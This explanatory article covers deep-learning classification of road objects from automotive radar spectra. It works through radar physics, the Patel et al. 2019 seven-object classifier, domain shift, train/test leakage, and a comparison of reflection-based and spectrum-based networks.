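# Deep learning for classifying road objects from automotive radar, and its reliability under new sensors and scenes

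## How a car's radar turns echoes into an object class

Automotive radar sends out radio waves about four millimetres long and measures their echoes from the road, the traffic and the roadside. Carmakers already use it for automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control because it works in the dark and loses little performance in fog or light rain. Those functions mostly need only an obstacle's position and how fast the gap is closing. A self-driving car must also identify the obstacle, because a pedestrian, unlike a stop sign, may step sideways, and because braking hard for something harmless is also dangerous.

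Object classification means giving an obstacle one name from a fixed list, such as car, pedestrian, bicycle or stop sign. Object detection is the wider task of locating and naming every object in a scene. Since about 2019, researchers have trained deep neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples, to do both from radar data. These networks can work well on data that resemble their training recordings. They can lose much of their accuracy on another street, in snow or with a different radar, while the probability attached to each answer stays high. Much of the reason is the physics of radar measurement.

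*Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Automotive Radar Spectra* (Patel, Rambach and colleagues, 2019) describes a radar and neural network for classifying seven stationary objects on a test track. Most of the figures below are specific to that set-up.

### From chirp to spectrum

Most car radars transmit a frequency-modulated continuous wave (FMCW) made up of chirps, which are signals whose frequency rises at a steady rate S across a bandwidth B during a time Tc. In *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors*, a white paper from the chip maker Texas Instruments, Iovescu and Rao (2020) describe a chirp that starts at 77 GHz and rises 4 GHz in 40 microseconds, so S is 100 MHz per microsecond.

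An object at distance d returns a copy of the chirp after a delay of 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the outgoing chirp has moved on to a higher frequency. A circuit called a mixer combines the two and leaves a tone at their difference, the beat frequency:

f = 2Sd/c

For an object 30 m away, the delay is 0.2 microseconds, so the chirp in the example gives a tone of 20 MHz. Objects at different distances give different tones at the same time. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, turns these tones into separate peaks, one for each distance. The mixer also keeps the electronics cheap, because its output needs sampling only at megahertz rates even when the chirp sweeps across gigahertz (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving*).

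The radar needs more than one chirp to measure speed. An object approaching at 1 m/s moves 40 micrometres in the 40 microseconds between two chirps, which is far too little to shift its range peak but enough to change the peak's phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives. The phase changes by 4πvTc/λ from one chirp to the next, where v is the speed, Tc the time between chirps and λ the wavelength. In this example, the change is about 7 degrees. The radar therefore sends a whole frame of chirps, and a second Fourier transform, taken across the chirps, converts the rate of phase change into a speed. This gives only the radial speed, the part of the motion directly towards or away from the radar. Together, the two transforms produce a range-Doppler spectrum, a grid of signal strength over distance and radial speed.

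The radar finds an object's angle by comparing the signals received at different antennas. A wave from the side reaches one antenna slightly before its neighbour, which creates a phase difference of 2πl·sin θ/λ, where l is the antenna spacing, θ the angle and λ the wavelength. A third Fourier transform, across the antennas, converts these differences into angles. Patel and colleagues used four transmitting and four receiving antennas. Each transmitter-receiver pair acts as one measuring position, so the eight antennas are equivalent to a row of sixteen. The result is the radar spectrum, a grid of received signal strength over range, speed and angle. Its slice over range and horizontal angle, called the range-azimuth spectrum, resembles a blurred map of the scene from above.

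### How fine the picture is

The amount of blur depends on how long a stretch of signal is transformed, because a Fourier transform over a stretch of length T can separate two frequencies only if they differ by more than 1/T.

Two objects a distance Δd apart give beat tones that differ by 2SΔd/c. The radar observes them for one chirp of length Tc, so the difference must exceed 1/Tc. Since S·Tc is the bandwidth B, the smallest separable distance is c/2B. For a given bandwidth, the chirp's length and starting frequency don't affect this distance, as *SpINRv2* (2025) notes. For speed, the phase of an echo from an object moving at speed v changes by 2v/λ cycles per second, so the smallest separable difference over a frame of length T is λ/2T. For angle, the radar measures phase across the antenna row instead of over time. The phase changes by sin θ/λ cycles per metre along the row, so two objects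 near the straight-ahead direction must be at least λ/D radians apart, where D is the row's width, or aperture. Towards the sides, the required separation grows by a factor of 1/cos θ.

The test-track radar worked at 77 GHz, where the wavelength is 3.9 mm.

| Quantity | Formula | Setting | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | c/2B | B = 1 GHz | 0.15 m |
| Radial speed | λ/2T | T = 15 ms | 0.13 m/s |
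| Angle | λ/D | D = 8.5 λ | 0.12 rad (6.7°) |

The first two figures are good. The angular resolution is poor, and its effect worsens with distance, because 0.12 rad spans 1.2 m at 10 m and 3.5 m at 30 m. At 30 m, the radar resolves depth in steps of 15 cm but width in steps broader than a car. A stop sign, a garbage container and the rear of a parked car all appear at that distance as smears of roughly the same width, which is determined almost entirely by the antenna. The radar on the test car had an aperture of about 3.3 cm, and it would need one of about 78 cm, or 200 wavelengths, to resolve width as finely as depth at 30 m.

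Newer radars have finer angular resolution. Zhou and colleagues gave a figure of about 1°, or half a metre at 30 m, for the "4D" radars then coming to market, which also measure height. They added that the output was still much sparser than that of a lidar (a laser scanner) with only 16 beams. *SSRaDNet*, a detection study from September 2026, still lists limited angular resolution and sparse measurements among the reasons why classification with conventional car radar is hard. A radar classifier therefore has to rely on the depth profile of the echo, its strength and its pattern of speeds, rather than on the outlines available to an image classifier.

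### What shapes an echo

Strength looks like an easy clue and is a treacherous one. The power P that returns from an object at distance R follows from the radar equation,

P = Pt·G²·λ²·σ / ((4π)³·R⁴)

where Pt is the transmitted power, G the antenna gain and σ the object's radar cross section, a measure in square metres of how well it reflects towards the radar. Because of the fourth power, an object at twice the distance returns one sixteenth of the power. Zhou and colleagues give average cross sections of around 10 m² for ordinary vehicles and 100 m² for large ones, with pedestrians and bicycles well below both. A truck at 100 m and a car at 56 m therefore return about the same power.

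An object's cross section also varies with the radar's frequency and the direction of view. *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, Guan and colleagues, 2023) lists both as factors, along with material, shape and surface features. The direction of view causes the most trouble for a classifier. A smooth metal panel reflects a 3.9 mm wave like a mirror, so it returns a strong echo when it is square to the radar but sends most of the power elsewhere when it is turned slightly. Patel and colleagues observed that, for this reason, the spectra and the network's output may change abruptly from one frame to the next.

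Some peaks in the spectrum are by-products of the Fourier transform. Transforming a finite stretch of signal produces a main peak with smaller peaks, called side lobes, on either side. Engineers lower the side lobes by tapering the signal with a window function before the transform, but the side lobes of a strong reflector can still reach into the cells of a weak neighbour. Strong echoes do hide weak ones in practice, and Zhou and colleagues mention metal poles and high curbs that mask real objects.

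An object's moving parts help a radar classify it. As a person walks towards the radar, the legs move alternately faster and slower than the torso, and each adds its own radial speed to the echo. This pattern of extra speeds is called the micro-Doppler signature. *Extraction of Human Limbs Based on Micro-Doppler-Range Trajectories Using Wideband Interferometric Radar* shows three components for a person walking with still arms, one from each leg and the strongest from the torso. The wheels and pedals of a moving bicycle produce a similar signature. With speed cells of 0.13 m/s, a car radar can detect much of this detail. Parked bicycles and stop signs have no such signature, which is why Patel and colleagues regarded stationary objects as harder to classify, though easier to record and label.

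### From spectrum to class

Most cells of a spectrum hold only noise and clutter, the unwanted echoes from the road surface and surroundings. The background level varies across the spectrum, so objects are usually detected with a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, which sets a separate threshold for each cell instead of a fixed one. The detector estimates the background Z from reference cells around the cell under test, skipping the immediate neighbours, called guard cells, because the object's own peak may spill into them. It reports a detection if the power in the cell under test exceeds αZ, where the factor α determines how often noise alone triggers a detection.

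The estimate of Z can be wrong when two objects are close together. If the detector averages the reference cells, a second object among them raises Z, and the first may then fall below the threshold. Patel and colleagues used an ordered-statistics variant, which sorts the reference cells by power and takes the value at a chosen rank as Z, so one strong neighbour has little effect on it.

One option is to keep only the detected peaks and pass them on as a point cloud, in which each point is a reflection with its range, angle, speed and strength. Commercial radars usually deliver their data in this form. It is compact, but Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* that everything below the detection threshold is lost before a network can learn from it. Yao and colleagues report that only a few points remain on a pedestrian.

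Patel and colleagues instead used the detector only to locate objects. Around each object's strongest peak, they cut a region of interest (ROI) out of the spectrum, spanning 5 m in range, 0.5 rad in azimuth and 0.7 m/s in speed, and kept the speed slice with the highest intensity. The resulting patch of the range-azimuth spectrum has 64 by 66 cells. It looks like a small image, but its cells are much finer than the sensor's resolution. At the resolutions above, the patch spans about 33 separable steps in range and only about four in angle. Its physical width also grows with distance, from 5 m at a range of 10 m to 15 m at 30 m, so a distant object often shares its patch with its neighbours.

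The patch goes into a convolutional neural network. The first layer has 32 filters, each a 3-by-3 grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the patch, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the signal values under them and adds up the products. The sum is high where the local pattern resembles the filter. The network sets negative sums to zero and then averages blocks of 2 by 2 cells, which halves the grid in both directions. Two more layers of the same kind, with 64 and 128 filters, each process the previous layer's output, so their filters respond to larger and more complex patterns. Two ordinary layers of 512 and 32 units then combine the results into one score per class. Training adjusts all the weights, including those in the filters, in small steps until the right class tends to get the highest score on the labelled patches.

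The last step, called softmax, turns the scores z into probabilities. For class k,

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

with the sum over all classes. The class with the largest p is the answer, and that p is the network's confidence. Suppose there are three classes with scores of 3, 1 and 0: softmax gives the first a confidence of 84%. If every score doubles, the answer stays the same and the confidence rises to 98%. Nothing in the formula ties either number to how often the network is right, and Patel (2022), in *Improving automotive radar spectra object classification using deep learning*, found such classifiers severely over-confident. The probabilities also always add up to one over the known classes. A road curb, which was not among the seven objects on the test track, would still come out as one of them.

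### Domain shift and the test for it

Training fits a network's weights to whatever the recordings contain, including patterns unrelated to the objects. Domain shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on (the source domain) and the data it later classifies (the target domain). Three kinds matter most for car radar.

A car's radar spectrum depends partly on its surroundings. A guardrail or concrete wall reflects radar waves much as a mirror reflects light, so part of the car's echo can bounce off it on the way to the sensor. That part arrives later and from another direction, adding a second peak to the spectrum, called a ghost, that moves like the real car. Training data recorded on an open test track contains few of these ghosts.

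Heavy rain weakens the radar wave on its way out and back and scatters some of it straight into the receiver, so the object's peak gets weaker and the background around it gets stronger. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that rain of 150 mm per hour, an extreme downpour, can cut a radar's detection range by up to 45%. They describe the effect of fog and light rain as negligible.

A different sensor changes the grid. If the antenna row is half as wide, the same bicycle at the same spot gives a peak twice as wide. Chirp design, sampling rate, CFAR settings and the maker's own processing also affect the data. Wu and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained on one sensor may learn that sensor's processing chain rather than anything general about radar.

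*Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (Zhang, Abdulatif and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a given change matters by comparing two models on the same target data. One is trained on the source domain and has score S(s→t), and the other is trained on the target domain and has score S(t→t). If S(t→t) is much higher, there is a domain shift from s to t. If the two scores are about equal, the domains overlap, or the source already covers the target. Zhang and colleagues explain that measuring how much one network's score drops from source to target data is misleading, because the target data may be harder or easier for any network.

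One of their own results shows the difference. The task was detection of sedans in K-Radar, a South Korean dataset with seven kinds of weather, and the measure was average precision, a score that rewards finding, placing and naming objects together. A detector trained only in normal weather scored 35.4 in normal weather and 72.0 in fog. Going by the naive comparison, fog doubles the performance of the radar. But a detector trained on the same number of frames from all seven kinds of weather scored 79.7 in fog. The fog recordings were evidently easier, and training in normal weather alone still cost about eight points there. (The mixed training set stands in here for a pure fog set, so this is a slightly loose version of the test.)

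### Why one drive must stay on one side of the split

All such scores assume that the test frames are new to the network, an assumption that is easy to break by accident with radar recordings. The test-track radar completed a measurement about every 57 milliseconds, in which time a car at 36 km/h travels 57 cm. The side that an object shows to the radar hardly changes over that distance, and centring each ROI on the strongest peak removes the 57 cm shift from the patch. Neighbouring frames are not always near-copies, because a small change of angle can change an echo abruptly, but they share the same object, surroundings, weather and sensor.

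An engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. When frames from one continuous drive are split this way, 91% of the held-out frames have at least one direct neighbour in the training set. Because of this data leakage, the network can score well by recalling a nearly identical patch, so a good score is weak evidence of how it will perform on a new street. Leakage also distorts the test for domain shift. If the target-trained model was trained on close copies of the test frames, S(t→t) is too high and the shift looks larger than it is.

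Assigning each recording entirely to training or testing helps avoid inflated scores, and *ADCNet* (2023) split its data by driving session for this reason. K-Radar's default split puts frames from the same recordings into both sets. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided it again, with 44 recordings for training and 14 for testing, and cautioned that their scores might be lower than the originally published ones because of the new split. *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* (2026) also proposes a stricter 44/14 split of the same 58 sequences, which leaves 19,843 training frames and 5,903 test frames after filtering.

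Separate drives can also leak information between training and test data if they cover the same place. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that data from the same areas of a city can violate independence, and *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) split its indoor recordings by building. The 2025 study also corrects its error bars for the similarity of neighbouring frames. The usual standard error divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of frames, which is valid only if the frames are independent. Ten minutes of driving at 57 milliseconds per measurement yield about 10,500 frames, and an error bar that treats them all as independent is far too narrow.

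## A network that names seven stationary objects

In 2019, Patel and colleagues, mainly at Bosch and the University of Stuttgart, tested their classifier on whole drives that they had kept out of its training data. They knew of no earlier work that had used deep learning on automotive radar spectra to classify several objects in a real scene. The best version of their network correctly classified about 65% of single measurements, compared with 14% for random guessing among seven classes. Pooling the network's answers over several seconds raised its accuracy well above 65%.

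### The track and the labels

The researchers placed a car, a construction barrier, a motorbike, a bicycle, a baby carriage, a garbage container and a stop sign on a test track. A vehicle with the radar on its front bumper drove between them and approached them from several directions, while nothing else moved. A stationary object's radial speed relative to the radar depends only on the vehicle's speed and the object's direction, so it shows that the object is stationary but not what it is.

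Labelling was easy because the objects did not move. The researchers recorded each object's position and tracked the vehicle using differential GPS, which corrects satellite positioning errors with a reference station. From these positions and the vehicle's velocity, they calculated the range, angle and radial speed at which each object should appear in the spectrum. This let them label the detections automatically instead of identifying objects by eye in blurred spectra.

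This method gives no label to a detection where no known object stands, such as an echo from a curb or a false alarm. The researchers cut out and classified only the labeled detections, so their accuracies apply to objects that the detector has already found and that belong to one of the seven classes.

The training set contained 39,126 patches from drives that crossed the track in straight lines, horizontally and diagonally. The 8,376 test patches came from drives that followed a series of curves. A validation set, used to choose settings such as the network's learning parameters without touching the test data, contained 12,212 patches from separate drives of both kinds. At one measurement every 57 milliseconds, the training set equals about 37 minutes of radar measurements of a single object, and the test set about eight minutes.

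A curved drive gives the radar sequences of viewing angles that a straight drive doesn't, so the test patches aren't near-copies of the training patches. The split is a fair test of new viewpoints, but the track, the radar and the seven objects stayed the same.

The network has the three convolutional layers and two ordinary layers described earlier, and most of its weights are in the first ordinary layer. If the filters preserve the size of the grid, the three rounds of averaging reduce the 64-by-66 patch to 8 by 8 cells, with 128 values in each. Connecting these 8,192 values to the layer's 512 units takes about 4.2 million weights, or more than 100 for every training patch. A network of that size can memorise much of its training set. To counter this, Patel and colleagues used dropout, which switches off a random share of a layer's units (here 40%) at each training step so that the network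 can't rely on any one of them. They considered the network small enough to run efficiently on a car's hardware.

### Distance as an extra clue

The patch's physical width grows with distance, so an object 4.5 m wide at 30 m fills as many columns as one 1.5 m wide at 10 m. Brightness is just as ambiguous, since echoes weaken with distance. The patch can also include neighbouring objects. In one example from the experiment, the patch around the construction barrier, 30.36 m away, has another object's echo in its corner.

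Patel and colleagues compared three inputs. The plain spectrum is the patch alone. The next version adds a second grid of the same size, the distance-to-centre map, in which each cell holds its physical distance in metres from the middle of the patch. For a cell at range r and angle θ, and a centre at range r₀ and angle θ₀, that distance is

d = √(r² + r₀² − 2·r·r₀·cos(θ − θ₀))

For an object almost straight ahead, a cell at the side edge of the patch is about 2.5 m from the centre at a range of 10 m, and 7.5 m at a range of 30 m. The map gives the network this scale and, indirectly, the object's range, so the network can learn to estimate size and to allow for the echo weakening with distance.

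The last version goes back to a single grid but fades its outer parts. Cells within 2.5 m of the centre keep their values, and the researchers multiplied every other cell by

exp(−0.5(d − 2.5))

At d = 4.5 m, the cell lies 2 m beyond the 2.5 m limit, so the factor is exp(−1), or 0.37. At 7.5 m it is 0.08. Patel and colleagues found the rate of 0.5 by trial and error, and chose the limit because most of the echoes from their objects fall within it.

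The formula dims the patch almost entirely to the sides. The patch extends only 2.5 m in front of the centre and 2.5 m behind it, so the depth profile through the middle never fades. For an object 10 m away, little changes except in the corners of the patch. At 30 m, only the middle third of the patch's width stays undimmed. This strip is 5 m wide, and the radar's angular resolution at that distance is 3.5 m. For distant objects, the network therefore works with something close to a depth profile and a dimmed view of the surroundings. Even after dimming, a neighbour 7.5 m away whose echo is ten times as high as the object's comes out at about 0.8 of the object's height.

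| Input | Class-averaged accuracy | Standard deviation over 30 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spectrum | 59.73% | 0.56 |
| Spectrum plus distance-to-centre map | 62.75% | 0.50 |
| Faded spectrum | 65.30% | 0.40 |

Class-averaged accuracy is the share of correct answers for each class, averaged over the seven classes. It keeps a frequent object from dominating the score, so a network that always answered "car" would get 14%, however many patches showed the car. For each input, the researchers trained 30 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The differences between the inputs are statistically significant (p < 0.01), which here means that they don't come from chance differences in starting weights. The researchers tested all the networks on the same patches of the same seven objects, so a spread of half a point doesn't show how much the score would vary on another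 track.

The lower two rows give the most informative comparison. The network that receives the spectrum and the map has all the information needed to calculate the faded spectrum, as well as the details that fading suppresses, but it scored 2.55 points lower. Fading must therefore have helped by suppressing echoes that don't belong to the object, which the network had failed to learn to disregard from 39,126 patches. Patel and colleagues had expected this. They argued that learning it from examples would take a much larger dataset, with objects in every part of the radar's field of view and different neighbours disturbing the echo. If the objects kept their places between drives, the plain network may also have learned to use a neighbour as a clue, which would mislead it on the curves.

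Patel and colleagues compared their convolutional networks with two simpler methods. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training patches that differ least from the new one, cell by cell, and assigns the most common class among them. They tried it with three patches and with five. A support vector machine separates the classes with a boundary, which can be curved in the version they used, that stays as far as possible from the closest training examples. The convolutional networks clearly outperformed both methods on every input.

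Both methods also did best on the faded spectrum. This makes sense for nearest neighbours, which cannot learn that some cells matter less than others and would otherwise count a nearby object's echo as much as the object's own. The distance map made nearest neighbours worse, which Patel and colleagues attribute to the method's known difficulty with large inputs. The map adds 4,224 numbers that depend only on where the object is, so the "nearest" training patch may be one recorded at the same distance. Neither baseline used a point cloud of reflections, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the network's advantage comes from using the spectrum.

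### Voting over time

An accuracy of 65% is too low for a car to act on, but the radar measures about 17 times a second. Patel and colleagues had the network classify each measurement separately, then gave the object the class with the most votes within a time window, breaking ties at random. They report that a one-second window improves accuracy by 18%, which would raise it from 65.3% to about 83% if they mean percentage points, or 77% if they mean a relative gain. Accuracy kept rising with longer windows, and they describe classification as almost perfect for objects that stay in view long enough.

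Seventeen votes should do even better than that. If each answer has a 65% chance of being right, independently of the others, the right class wins a majority of the 17 votes in 90% of cases. With seven classes, it can also win without a majority because the wrong votes can be split among the other six, so the vote would be right in more than 90% of cases.

The votes aren't independent, though, any more than neighbouring frames are in a random split. Whatever fooled the network once is likely to fool it again 57 milliseconds later. If the correlation between any two votes is ρ, the average of n votes is only as reliable as that of

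n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take ρ = 0.3 as an illustration. The 17 votes of one second are then worth about three, and a majority of three independent votes is right only 72% of the time. The 70 votes of four seconds are worth barely more, 3.2. In practice, longer windows help because the car moves on and sees the object from another side, which makes later errors less like the earlier ones. A faster radar that took more measurements from the same spot would gain much less.

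Voting can also make results worse. If the network gives an object the same wrong name in more than half of the measurements, a vote over many measurements will almost always choose that name. This may be why voting severely worsened the results of nearest neighbours and the support vector machine, whose answers from single measurements were less accurate before voting.

The errors that remained after voting fit the same explanation. In single measurements, the network did best on large objects such as the car and the barrier. It confused the bicycle with the motorbike and the garbage container with the baby carriage. Voting over a four-second window removed many of these confusions, but the network still mixed up containers and carriages because their spectra look alike. Patel and colleagues remark that an object's exact identity matters less than whether the vehicle must brake for it. By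 that standard, mistaking a baby carriage for a garbage container is about the worst of these errors, while mistaking a bicycle for a motorbike is minor.

A car travels farther while it waits for more votes. At 50 km/h, it covers 14 m in one second and 56 m in four. The vote also requires that all the patches in the window belong to the same object. On the track, satellite positions can confirm this, but a car in traffic would have to follow each object from one measurement to the next and would sometimes make mistakes. Patel and colleagues also tried giving the network several measurements at once, but the resulting network was much more complex and did no better than the vote.

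### One car is not a class

The experiment had 8,376 test patches but only seven objects, all of which were also in the training data. The class "car" consisted of one car. A network could score well by learning the depth profile of that particular vehicle, with its bumper, wheel arches and mirrors, without learning anything that other cars share. The test can't show whether the network recognizes cars in general or only this one, and more drives past the same car would not help. Finding out would require testing on a car that was not in the training data, and preferably on many, since a single new car might happen to resemble the original.

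This affects the comparisons between inputs less, because the seven objects were the same for every network, so it is reasonable to conclude that fading and voting help. The 65% score measures recognition of seven known objects from new angles, and there is no strong reason to expect the same score for containers and carriages in general. Patel and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned to record several instances of each class. They later recorded a second scene, which provided part of the data for *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (Patel, Beluch and colleagues, 2021).

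The experiment also did not measure how much harder stationary objects are than moving ones, since it included no moving objects. The claim that they are harder rests on their lack of a micro-Doppler signature. Saini, Tercan and Meisen (2025) provide some support in *Graph Query Networks for Object Detection with Automotive Radar*, a study of detection from reflections. They added a module that groups radar features into a small graph for each object and models how the parts relate. On a private dataset with separate labels for moving and stationary vehicles, the module helped most with pedestrians, bicycles and stationary vehicles, and less with moving vehicles. They explain that stationary vehicles often return few reflections and have weak Doppler signatures. This fits the claim, although a larger gain from one module is indirect evidence of difficulty.

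### Little public data on things that stand still

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the classification of stationary road objects from spectra on public data. A large part of the reason is how the public datasets are labeled. RadarScenes, recorded in real traffic with four car radars, has ten classes for moving objects but does not label the detections of static objects individually, as *Redefining Radar Segmentation* (2025) points out. *Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (2025) describes two other public datasets, RADDet, for detecting dynamic road users, and CARRADA, which covers pedestrians, cars and bicyclists. Based on these descriptions, neither dataset probably has labels for stationary objects such as barriers and garbage containers.

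The large nuScenes dataset, from Boston and Singapore, includes stationary objects, but its radar data are sparse point clouds, so there is no spectrum to cut a patch from. Its users also tend to leave those objects out. *If It Moves, Radar Knows* (2026) counted only objects faster than 0.5 m/s in its nuScenes test, and Saini and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring mainly cars. In the labels for *RadarOSV* (2026), a system that maps a scene and its motion from radar, only moving objects have a class, and a parked car is labeled "static" like the background.

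Spectra from newer, higher-resolution radars are even scarcer. *Revisiting Radar Perception With Spectral Point Clouds* (2026) identifies only three datasets that include them, RADIal, K-Radar and RaDelft, and reports that RaDelft's labels lack quality. Repeating the 2019 experiment on public data would probably require adding labels for the stationary objects first.

The closest recent counterpart is *RadarCNN* (Hägele, Seguel and colleagues, 2026), which classified five objects indoors: a ceramic cup, a laptop charger, a computer mouse, a pack of chewing gum and a water bottle. The radar had about the same angular resolution as the one on the test track, 6.7°, but five times the bandwidth, which gives range steps of 3 cm. The researchers recorded each object in 80 orientations and trained a small convolutional network on raw samples from 300 of the 400 recordings, without any Fourier transform.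 On the remaining 100, the network's accuracy was 97% to 99%, depending on which part of the signal it received.

These figures aren't comparable with the 65% from the test track, because the objects, distances and surroundings all differ. Hägele and colleagues say a main reason for their high accuracy is that the training and test samples were similar. They then covered the objects with a carton, which radar waves can partly penetrate, and recorded 200 more samples without retraining the network. Accuracy fell to between 45.5% and 63.5%, compared with 20% for guessing. The network still recognised the cup and the chewing gum well, but it never identified some of the other objects.

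## Moving road users, and the choice between spectra and reflections

The 2019 network classified stationary objects. An automatic emergency brake has to distinguish moving pedestrians and cyclists from objects the car could drive over, such as a drinks can. Two teams at Bosch built classifiers for this task from different kinds of data. *DEEPREFLECS* (Ulrich, Gläser and Timm, 2020) uses only the list of reflections that remains after detection. *DeepHybrid* (Cozma, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) uses the spectrum and one attribute of the reflections.

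Both teams recorded much the same situation, in which a vehicle with a radar drove towards an object on a test track and braked just before reaching it. Cars and small objects stood still, while dummies of pedestrians and cyclists crossed in front of the vehicle. Crossing is the hard case for a radar because little of the motion is radial. A dummy that crosses at 5 km/h, 10° to one side of straight ahead, has a radial speed of 0.24 m/s, and its micro-Doppler signature shrinks in the same proportion.

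### A list of reflections

The network of Ulrich and colleagues classifies objects using the output of conventional radar processing. A CFAR detector picks out the peaks, and a tracker, the software that follows objects from one measurement to the next, assigns each reflection to an object. The network then receives one object's reflections from a single measurement. Five numbers describe each reflection: two position coordinates, its radar cross section, its range, and its radial speed after subtracting the vehicle's own motion. The position coordinates run along the object's own axes, so a car's reflections form a similar pattern wherever the car is.

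A list of reflections has no fixed length and no meaningful order, but an ordinary layer would treat a reordered list as a different input. Ulrich and colleagues therefore apply one small set of weights to each reflection separately, turning its five numbers into 16 features. They then take the maximum of each feature over the whole list, which works for any length and doesn't depend on the order.

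The global context layer then attaches these 16 maxima to each reflection's own 16 features. If one feature is a position, its maximum belongs to the outermost reflection, so later layers can use it to estimate the object's length or width. Another set of shared weights turns the 32 numbers into 32 new features. Taking the maximum of each feature across the reflections leaves a single row, which the last layer converts into a probability for each of four classes. Layers of this size have 96, 1,056 and 132 weights, which add up to the 1,284 that Ulrich and colleagues report. A single layer of the 2019 network had about 4.2 million.

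The dataset contained 1,890 approaches to an object, with 214,145 measurements taken within 75 m. Ulrich and colleagues assigned whole approaches to training (60%), validation (20%) or testing (20%). They compared their network with a random forest and a convolutional network. The random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote, used hand-designed statistics such as the spread of the reflections in range and speed. The convolutional network received the reflections on a grid of 11 by 11 cells, covering 4 m by 4 m around the object.

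| Method | All samples | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Non-obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReflecs | 93.4% | 95.8% | 83.9% | 71.4% | 97.6% |
| Random forest | 90.4% | 96.6% | 78.5% | 47.0% | 92.0% |
| Grid network | 84.3% | 86.6% | 61.9% | 54.7% | 95.4% |

More than half of the samples show cars, so a classifier that labeled every sample "car" would get about 54% in the first column. The cyclist column is more informative, and DeepReflecs scores 24 points higher than the random forest there. But that column is based on only 55 independent cases, a fifth of the 275 cyclist approaches.

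Removing the global context layer lowered accuracy for cyclists from 71.4% to 58.9% but raised it for pedestrians from 83.9% to 87.3%. Networks often confuse the two classes, so part of the layer's gain for cyclists may come from shifting the boundary between them rather than from recognizing either class better.

The grid network's poor result is not evidence against spectra, because its input was the same reflections that DeepReflecs used. The network had 232,628 parameters, and the reflections were spread over 121 cells, many of them empty. Ulrich and colleagues suggest that the empty cells explain its low score.

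### A patch of spectrum with cross sections added

Cozma and colleagues used a prototype 76.5 GHz radar with a bandwidth of 850 MHz and a measurement time of 16 ms. By the formulas given earlier, its resolution is 0.18 m in range and 0.12 m/s in radial speed. Its chirps differ slightly in frequency, so the axes of its spectrum mix range and speed, but Cozma and colleagues say their method also works with ordinary chirps and a standard range-Doppler spectrum.

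A CFAR detector again finds the reflections first. The software calculates angles only for these reflections, which takes less computation than calculating one for every cell. It uses the resulting positions to assign the reflections to objects. It then cuts a small rectangle out of the spectrum around each of an object's reflections and combines the rectangles into one ROI of 32 by 32 cells, centred on the strongest peak. The rest of the ROI stays empty, whereas Patel and colleagues in 2019 had dimmed the surroundings according to distance.

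The network has two branches. One processes the ROI with convolutional layers. The other takes up to 30 radar cross sections, one per reflection, and handles them much as DeepReflects does its list, by applying shared weights and then taking the maximum. Two ordinary layers combine the results and assign one of four classes: car, pedestrian, two-wheeler or overridable object. The overridable objects include a coke can, metal sections and corner reflectors, which are small metal shapes that return a strong echo.

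The recordings covered 1,663 object tracks, including eight types of parked car, a clear improvement on the single car used in 2019. Cozma and colleagues used 70% of the measurements for training (about 45,000 samples), 10% for validation (about 7,000) and 20% for testing (about 13,000). They kept all frames from one measurement in the same set. However, they did not reserve any type of car for testing, so the network may have been trained on the same cars it was tested on.

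They trained each version ten times from different starting weights and took the mean of the class-averaged accuracies. With the ROI alone, the network reached 84.2%. Adding the cross sections raised this to 89.9%, with accuracy rising from 65% to 77% for two-wheelers and from 80.4% to 87.4% for pedestrians. The cross sections alone gave only 61.4%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 77.3%.

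The second branch improves the result by 5.7 points and adds only 560 parameters to about 25,000. It probably helps because the ROI is centred on the object's own peak and so doesn't show how far away the object is. A weak peak could come from a nearby bicycle or a distant car. The cross section is already corrected for distance, so it gives the network information that the ROI lacks.

### A search through a thousand networks

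Cozma and colleagues first designed the spectrum branch by hand. Their best version had almost 101,000 parameters and a class-averaged accuracy of 84.6% on the validation set. They then used an evolutionary search to look for a smaller design.

The search starts from a simple seed network and repeatedly makes small changes, such as adding or removing a layer or altering the size, step width or number of the filters. It trains each new network, measures its validation accuracy, and counts its parameters and the multiplications it needs. It then makes further changes to the promising networks. A network counts as optimal if no other is at least as good on all three measures and better on one. The search trained 1,000 networks in about two hours on ten graphics processors.

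The network that Cozma and colleagues selected has fewer but larger filters. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is the filter area times the number of input channels times the number of filters. Halving the number of filters in two successive layers therefore cuts the second layer's weights to a quarter, while enlarging its filters from 3-by-3 to 5-by-5 multiplies them by only 2.8. The selected network also moves its first filters in larger steps, which shrinks the grid immediately and makes separate pooling layers unnecessary.

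It is unclear how much smaller the selected network is than the hand-made one. Cozma and colleagues claim almost one order of magnitude in their summary and a factor of seven in the main text, but the counts they give, 101,000 and 25,000, differ by a factor of four. The selected network also needs slightly more multiplications, so it saves memory but not computing time. "The same accuracy" refers to accuracy on the validation set, which was also used to choose among 1,000 candidates, so it slightly overstates how well the selected network performs.

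### What each side has shown

Cozma and colleagues favour spectra because detection discards information, such as the faint edge of a peak, whose shape might help identify the object. Their method recovers some of this information by including the cells around each detected peak. An echo too weak to trigger a detection still reaches the network only if it lies next to a stronger one.

Ulrich and colleagues accept that spectra contain more information than reflections, but call this advantage "mainly theoretical" because it assumes unlimited network capacity and training data. They argue that a large input needs a large network, which easily overfits a small labelled dataset. Spectra can also need orders of magnitude more memory and bandwidth. A spectrum depends so much on the chirps and the sensor that each version of a radar might need its own training data, whereas reflections generalise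 well across versions.

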